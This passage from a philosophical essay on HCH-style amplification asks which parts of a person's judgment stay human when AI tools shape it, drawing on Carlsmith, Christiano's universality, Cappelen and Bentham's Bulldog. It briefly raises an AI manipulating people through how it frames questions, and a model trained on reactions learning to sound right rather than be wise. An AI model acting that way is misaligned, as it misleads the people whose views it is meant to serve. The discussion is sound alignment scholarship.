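The most obvious candidate for what remains human is the set of judgments Hugh started with, though he can revise any one of them as long as he does so on the basis of the others. A Hugh born in 1750 might think slavery is acceptable. If he reads a former slave's memoir and changes his mind, he has lost one of his starting judgments, and a high faithfulness weight would count that against him. But his conclusion is still his own if he reached it from other things he believed, such as that cruelty is wrong. A present-day Hugh may need to revise some of his judgments too. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who doubted that any past society had avoided systematic oppression, needless wars and torture. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to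 avoid serious moral error.

Choosing the questions is a weaker candidate for what remains human. Hugh chose the question about the flood wall, but the AI model's essay answered it for him. He can also judge for himself on a question he would never have chosen. As Bentham's Bulldog points out, people who ignore the suffering of wild animals have mostly never thought about it, which is different from deciding that it doesn't matter. If a tool prompts Hugh to consider what the wall would do to the fish in the marsh, he may change his answer completely, but he still decides how much the fish count.

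The decision to trust a tool has a better claim to remain human. In his University of Hong Kong lecture *What Are Universities For When AI Can Think?*, Cappelen (2026) grants that nobody has ever reasoned alone. He uses "judgment" to mean deciding when to defer and when to resist. An AI can recommend either, but its recommendation doesn't become a belief until someone adopts it, so "the final node has to be a person". His simplest example is rakfisk, a fermented Norwegian trout. No expert can tell you whether it is delicious to you, because your own response makes the answer true. Many philosophers think something similar about justice and beauty. Cappelen argues that if they are right, even a very capable AI can't supply the answer, because the person's response is part of what would make any answer true.

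Cappelen is right that nobody can believe something on Hugh's behalf. But this applies to the product 1,761,669 as much as to justice, and it also applied when Hugh sent the pasted essay up the tree. A person can take up an answer with almost no thought. Cappelen asks for more, since he wants people to take up answers "on reflection" and warns against living on borrowed endorsements. His requirement therefore depends on the reflection, and merely deciding to trust an answer isn't enough.

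Hugh has more control if he can reject an answer after he sees it, but this veto works best against answers that surprise him. Suppose a valuation program lowers its estimate of a marsh's value by 5% at each update, and Hugh objects only when a single update changes it by more than 10%. He will never object, and after twenty updates the estimate will be 36% of what it was. A copy who compared the first version with the last would catch this, but no copy would catch a mistake in an answer that none of them could evaluate.

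The last candidate is the way Hugh extends his concepts to new cases. Say he and Anna have both judged that twenty marshes in the county are worth protecting. All twenty are wet, full of birds and shaped by the tides. Behind the wall, pumps would keep the ground wet and the birds would stay, but the tides would no longer reach the marsh. "Protect wet ground with birds" and "protect ground that the tides shape" both fit all twenty verdicts, but only the first would protect the pumped marsh. If a program picks between them, Hugh still has his starting judgments, his question, his decision to trust and his veto, but the program has determined what he values. Extending concepts is therefore the most important of the five, at least for new cases, which a tree that does ambitious work will meet constantly.

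### Our way of extending concepts, or the right way

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith compares familiar cases to an AI system's training data. People know roughly how "honest" or "harmful" applies to everyday situations, and much of philosophy is working out how to apply such words elsewhere. One of his examples is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to this question. People with different values will answer it differently, and so may people who share the same values but refine them differently. Carlsmith thinks we may still care about one way of extending the practice because it is "ours", even though it is probably complicated and we can't describe it well.

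If he is right, teaching an AI to do philosophy is more like raising it in a particular culture than teaching it mathematics. He also accepts that people may differ in their philosophy as they do in their values, so we have to decide whose philosophy an AI should learn, just as we have to decide whom it should be aligned to. HCH simply uses Hugh's philosophy and Hugh's values.

This view supports the third premise but changes what it should require. The process should extend concepts as the human would, and what carries it out is secondary. Carlsmith wants AIs that can extend human concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection, and that actually do so, but he doesn't insist that a person do the extending. By that standard, a program could decide about the pumped marsh as long as it decided as Hugh would, which is also all anyone asks of a copy of Hugh.

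It is hard to check whether a program meets this standard. Carlsmith notes that when two philosophers apply a concept differently, it isn't always clear whether they began with different concepts or extended the same one by different methods. His most worrying example is manipulation. An AI may foresee that a person will answer A if it explains the situation one way and B if it explains it another way. It then can't find out what counts as manipulation by asking the person, because any way of asking influences the answer. A tree of Hughs has the same problem, as it did when facts were presented in different formats.

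Carlsmith also gives reasons to think the worry is limited. There may be no answer to whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer is alive, but the pattern may also have little of what someone who values life cares about in living things. An AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", could still be honest in all the cases that matter.

Bentham's Bulldog would ask why it matters that a way of extending concepts is ours. If there are moral facts, a better reasoner is more likely to find them, and coming from a human doesn't count in a conclusion's favour. Abolishing slavery was a good idea whether or not it fitted the way people in 1750 extended their concepts. He would therefore hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values in response to moral argument, once people have good evidence that the AIs are trustworthy and skilled at philosophy.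 He thinks trying to preserve our present values is no safer, because values drift over long periods unless somebody locks them in, and he asks us to imagine an earlier society having locked in its own.

Hugh might reply that he cares about the marsh, not about whatever turns out to be good. Bentham's Bulldog answers that if you would refuse a drink after learning it was poisoned, you have a reason to refuse it now. Similarly, if there are moral facts, they describe something like what your idealized self would care about, so you have reason to care about it too. The argument works well for poison because everyone agrees that knowing what is in the glass is an improvement. But for the marsh, Hugh has a different idealized self for each set of tools, and the argument gives him no way to choose among them.

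The case for handing decisions to AIs also relies on human judgment if there are no moral facts. In that event, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to act as a parliament of the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. In his example, 50% of people would want the greatest total well-being, 30% would give priority to people who exist anyway, and 20% would count a life as an improvement only above some critical level. So he rejects the third premise only on the assumption that moral facts exist. Without them, human reflection determines each theory's share of the votes, and the tools people reflect with affect those shares. Suppose the parliament considers a proposal to create a vast number of barely happy people at some cost to those already alive. The first group would vote for it and the other two against, which is a tie. If a different set of tools moved 5% of people from the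 first group to the third, the proposal would lose by 55 to 45.

### The four-year-old and the adult

Christiano approached the same disagreement by asking whether good reasoning has a threshold. A four-year-old with a perfect oracle for her own considered judgment would still play terrible chess, while an adult with one would play perfectly. Chess therefore has a level of competence above which everyone reaches the same answers, and ordinary adults are above it. Christiano called this property universality and thought there was a good chance that adult judgment has it more generally. The adult succeeds at chess by thinking to ask the oracle about method and having a few days to use what they learn. An adult who had only seconds would do no better than the child.

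Christiano accepted that he might be wrong. If there is no such threshold, the child's failure is strong evidence that adults will fail too, and someone much wiser would see our considered judgment as we see hers. He thought the result might be acceptable anyway, since considered judgment is probably much wiser than people are now. But a person below the threshold can't easily tell that they are below it. The child's answers would also satisfy J = R[J], so more of her own kind of reflection would only confirm them.

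The comparison also creates a problem for a strict reading of the third premise. A child becomes an adult with the help of parents, schools and books that she didn't choose. If outside content disqualifies a judgment, Hugh's judgments were never his own, even before he touched a computer. HCH avoids this problem by starting with Hugh as he is when he sits down, so that only what happens afterwards counts. That starting point is sensible but arbitrary. If Hugh had spent the previous year with an AI adviser, he would bring its influence with him.

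Christiano later gave universality a technical definition in *Towards formalizing universality*. He asked whether some kinds of reasoning work but are impossible for humans to understand. A tree counts as universal if, for any computation somewhat simpler than itself, a judge who learns what both believe would always go with the tree:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

E is the judge's expectation, E₁ is the tree's and E₂ is the computation's. X is any quantity within fixed limits, and Φ is any simple fact about the two sets of beliefs. If the judge hears that the tree puts the chance of a flood at 10% and that the hydrological model's estimate is 4%, the judge should put the chance at 10%.

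This is demanding, because to earn such trust the tree has to understand whatever a successful model has got right. If a program predicts well by deduction from a few axioms, for example, the tree can calculate how well those axioms explain past observations, conclude that they are probably true, and follow the deductions itself. A universal tree would therefore have much less need to defer to its tools. It would use the unchecked outputs in the first premise only for convenience, since the copies could work out why each one was right.

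Universality in this sense depends on the judge. A debate that Alice referees can't be universal for Paul unless he believes that she knows everything he knows. The judge may also trust one computation and distrust another that gives the same answer, because the first worked out the answer and the second had it written in. So there can be a good reason to ask where an answer came from, but that reason concerns evidence and would apply equally to a human who guessed.

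The definition covers beliefs about quantities but leaves open how much anything matters. Hugh and Anna could both have universal trees and agree on every forecast for the ten towns, yet one could want walls at 50 floodings and the other at 300. If questions of value were like chess and every competent deliberator gave the same answers, the result would not be specific to Hugh. If aliens and machines agreed as well, it would not be specific to humans either. The third premise would then not matter in practice, because a reliable machine could replace Hugh without changing any answer. If competent deliberators disagree, the answer depends on who started, and it makes sense to insist on starting with Hugh.

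The history of philosophy suggests divergence. Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, lists disputes that argument has failed to settle, including whether morality is objective and whether consequences alone make actions right. Philosophers keep returning to theories that were supposedly refuted. This is good evidence about what philosophers do in a lifetime of ordinary work, but weaker evidence about HCH trees, because no philosopher has had a billion copies of themselves to consult. Settled questions also tend to move from philosophy to other subjects, which makes the remaining disagreement look more hopeless than it is.

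AI models might provide better evidence. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several models separately and trusting them on the subjects where they agree. He admits that an ideal Kantian, who puts duties first, and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case greater skill would never make them agree. Agreement would also be hard to interpret, because models that learned from the same books may agree for that reason alone. Cappelen, by contrast, argues that a more capable model learns from the same human disagreement and will amplify it instead of resolving it.

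### Galaxy Joe and the reliability of people

A person might not recognise the result of a process that began with human judgment. In Carlsmith's essay on idealized values, Joe asks his idealized self, "galaxy Joe", about the patterns of light that galaxy Joe prefers to puppies. Galaxy Joe says they are "kind of like happiness", compares them to abstract jazz, and admits that they are probably not conscious. He adds that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Joe has no obvious way to tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious that he can't or has become a stranger to him.

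The third premise says only that human reflection is necessary, so Galaxy Joe isn't a counterexample to it. He does show that human reflection isn't sufficient. Every deliberator in HCH is ordinary, but a tree of a billion of them could still produce a recommendation that the Hugh at the top finds just as strange and doesn't understand, even though he knows every adviser personally.

Carlsmith thinks no hypothetical self has the final say. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself who can go anywhere and has endless patience but is no cleverer than he is, and he trusts that ghost a great deal. If the ghost copies itself, alters its own mind and builds a civilization, he gradually trusts it less. He doesn't think there has to be a fact about where his trust should stop. He sees the ghosts as advisers, and he has to choose which to listen to.

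He supports this with a puzzle. Suppose something is good if you would think it good with full information. You now have full information and ask whether pleasure is good. The definition says it is good if you think so, but that is what you were trying to work out. At some point you have to make up your mind instead of predicting what you will decide. The same puzzle arises in a tree when a copy is asked how much the marsh matters and only asks another copy what Hugh would say. Eventually some copy has to say "fifty floodings", and no prediction program can replace him unless there is a decision for it to predict. On this view, premise 3 is right that a person has to contribute something. But if the person may also reject the finished answer, the tree advises him and doesn't define what he should think.

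Wei Dai raises a more basic doubt about whether human reasoning is good enough to serve as the standard at all. He once invited supporters of HCH to imagine a future historian explaining why it was a good target for AI even though people reason so badly. One of his examples is Newcomb's problem. An open box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000, while those who take both average $11,000. Defenders of taking both reply that the contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both always leaves you $1,000 richer. Dai regards taking both as a mistake, but observes that most professional decision theorists seem to do so, even after years of thinking about the problem.

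If Dai is right, premise 3 protects something that isn't worth protecting. But his example is an objection to HCH only as a way of finding the truth. If HCH defines Hugh's enlightened judgment, a Hugh who always takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem after considering every argument has just revealed his view. Dai's other example, overconfidence, is harder to answer this way. If Hugh is right only 70% of the time when he claims to be 90% sure, he is failing by a standard he accepts himself, and all his copies fail the same way. A tool that corrected his confidence would make the answers more faithful to what he was trying to do.

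Distrust of human reasoning is also a weak reason to hand the whole question to a machine. We have some grounds for thinking a few people make progress in philosophy, and fewer for thinking AI models do. A model that learns from people's reactions may become good at sounding right to them, and its makers would find it hard to tell this from wisdom.

### Whether Hugh's endorsement is enough

Letting Hugh use any tools he approves of without their help would give the process a kind of authority, but it wouldn't make the tools' conclusions his own judgments. He might approve the tools in advance by reading and signing a description of them. Bentham's Bulldog compares handing decisions to AIs with electing representatives. Voters authorise the laws their representatives pass, but they don't necessarily agree with each one. Similarly, if Hugh lets a friend book his holiday and she chooses Lisbon,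 her choice isn't his judgment about where to go.

Approval afterwards is more informative, because Hugh can see what he is approving. In ordinary life, though, the process has already changed the person judging it, as Carlsmith's egoist novel changes its reader. HCH can avoid this problem by asking a new copy of Hugh, who hasn't been through the process, to judge the answer. The tree could run four trials, each with a new copy who reads the case for the answer and the best case against it, using two reading orders and two sets of tools to prepare the cases. If the copies approve in all four, the answer has passed a serious test, but if they always side with whatever they read last, their approval isn't evidence for the answer.

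The test can be too strict if the new copy knows too little. A Hugh from 1750 might reject the abolition of slavery if he saw only the conclusion, and any Hugh would reject galaxy Joe whether or not galaxy Joe was right. The test is too lax if the copy gets every tool back, because he may then approve of whatever the tools lead him to. A reasonable compromise is to let him keep the tools that supply tested facts, take away those that weigh one value against another, and show him any such weighing the answer depends on.

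Premise 3 could then drop its demand about where all the content comes from. It would require only that a copy of Hugh either made each of those weighings or accepted it under these conditions. In the ten-town example, the new gauge survey passes, and Hugh's three changed answers stand. The discount rate doesn't pass until somebody shows it to him. If he considers the arguments for and against 3% and decides that later floods matter less, the same three answers become his own and the table doesn't change. If he decides that they matter just as much, Towns 3, 4 and 5 get their walls.

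This approach may not work for the pumped marsh. Hugh's copies could read everything about tides and birds and still disagree depending on which they read about first. Hugh would then have no settled judgment for a program to follow or displace. He could still decide for himself, but the tree would have prompted him to form a view rather than shown him one he already had.
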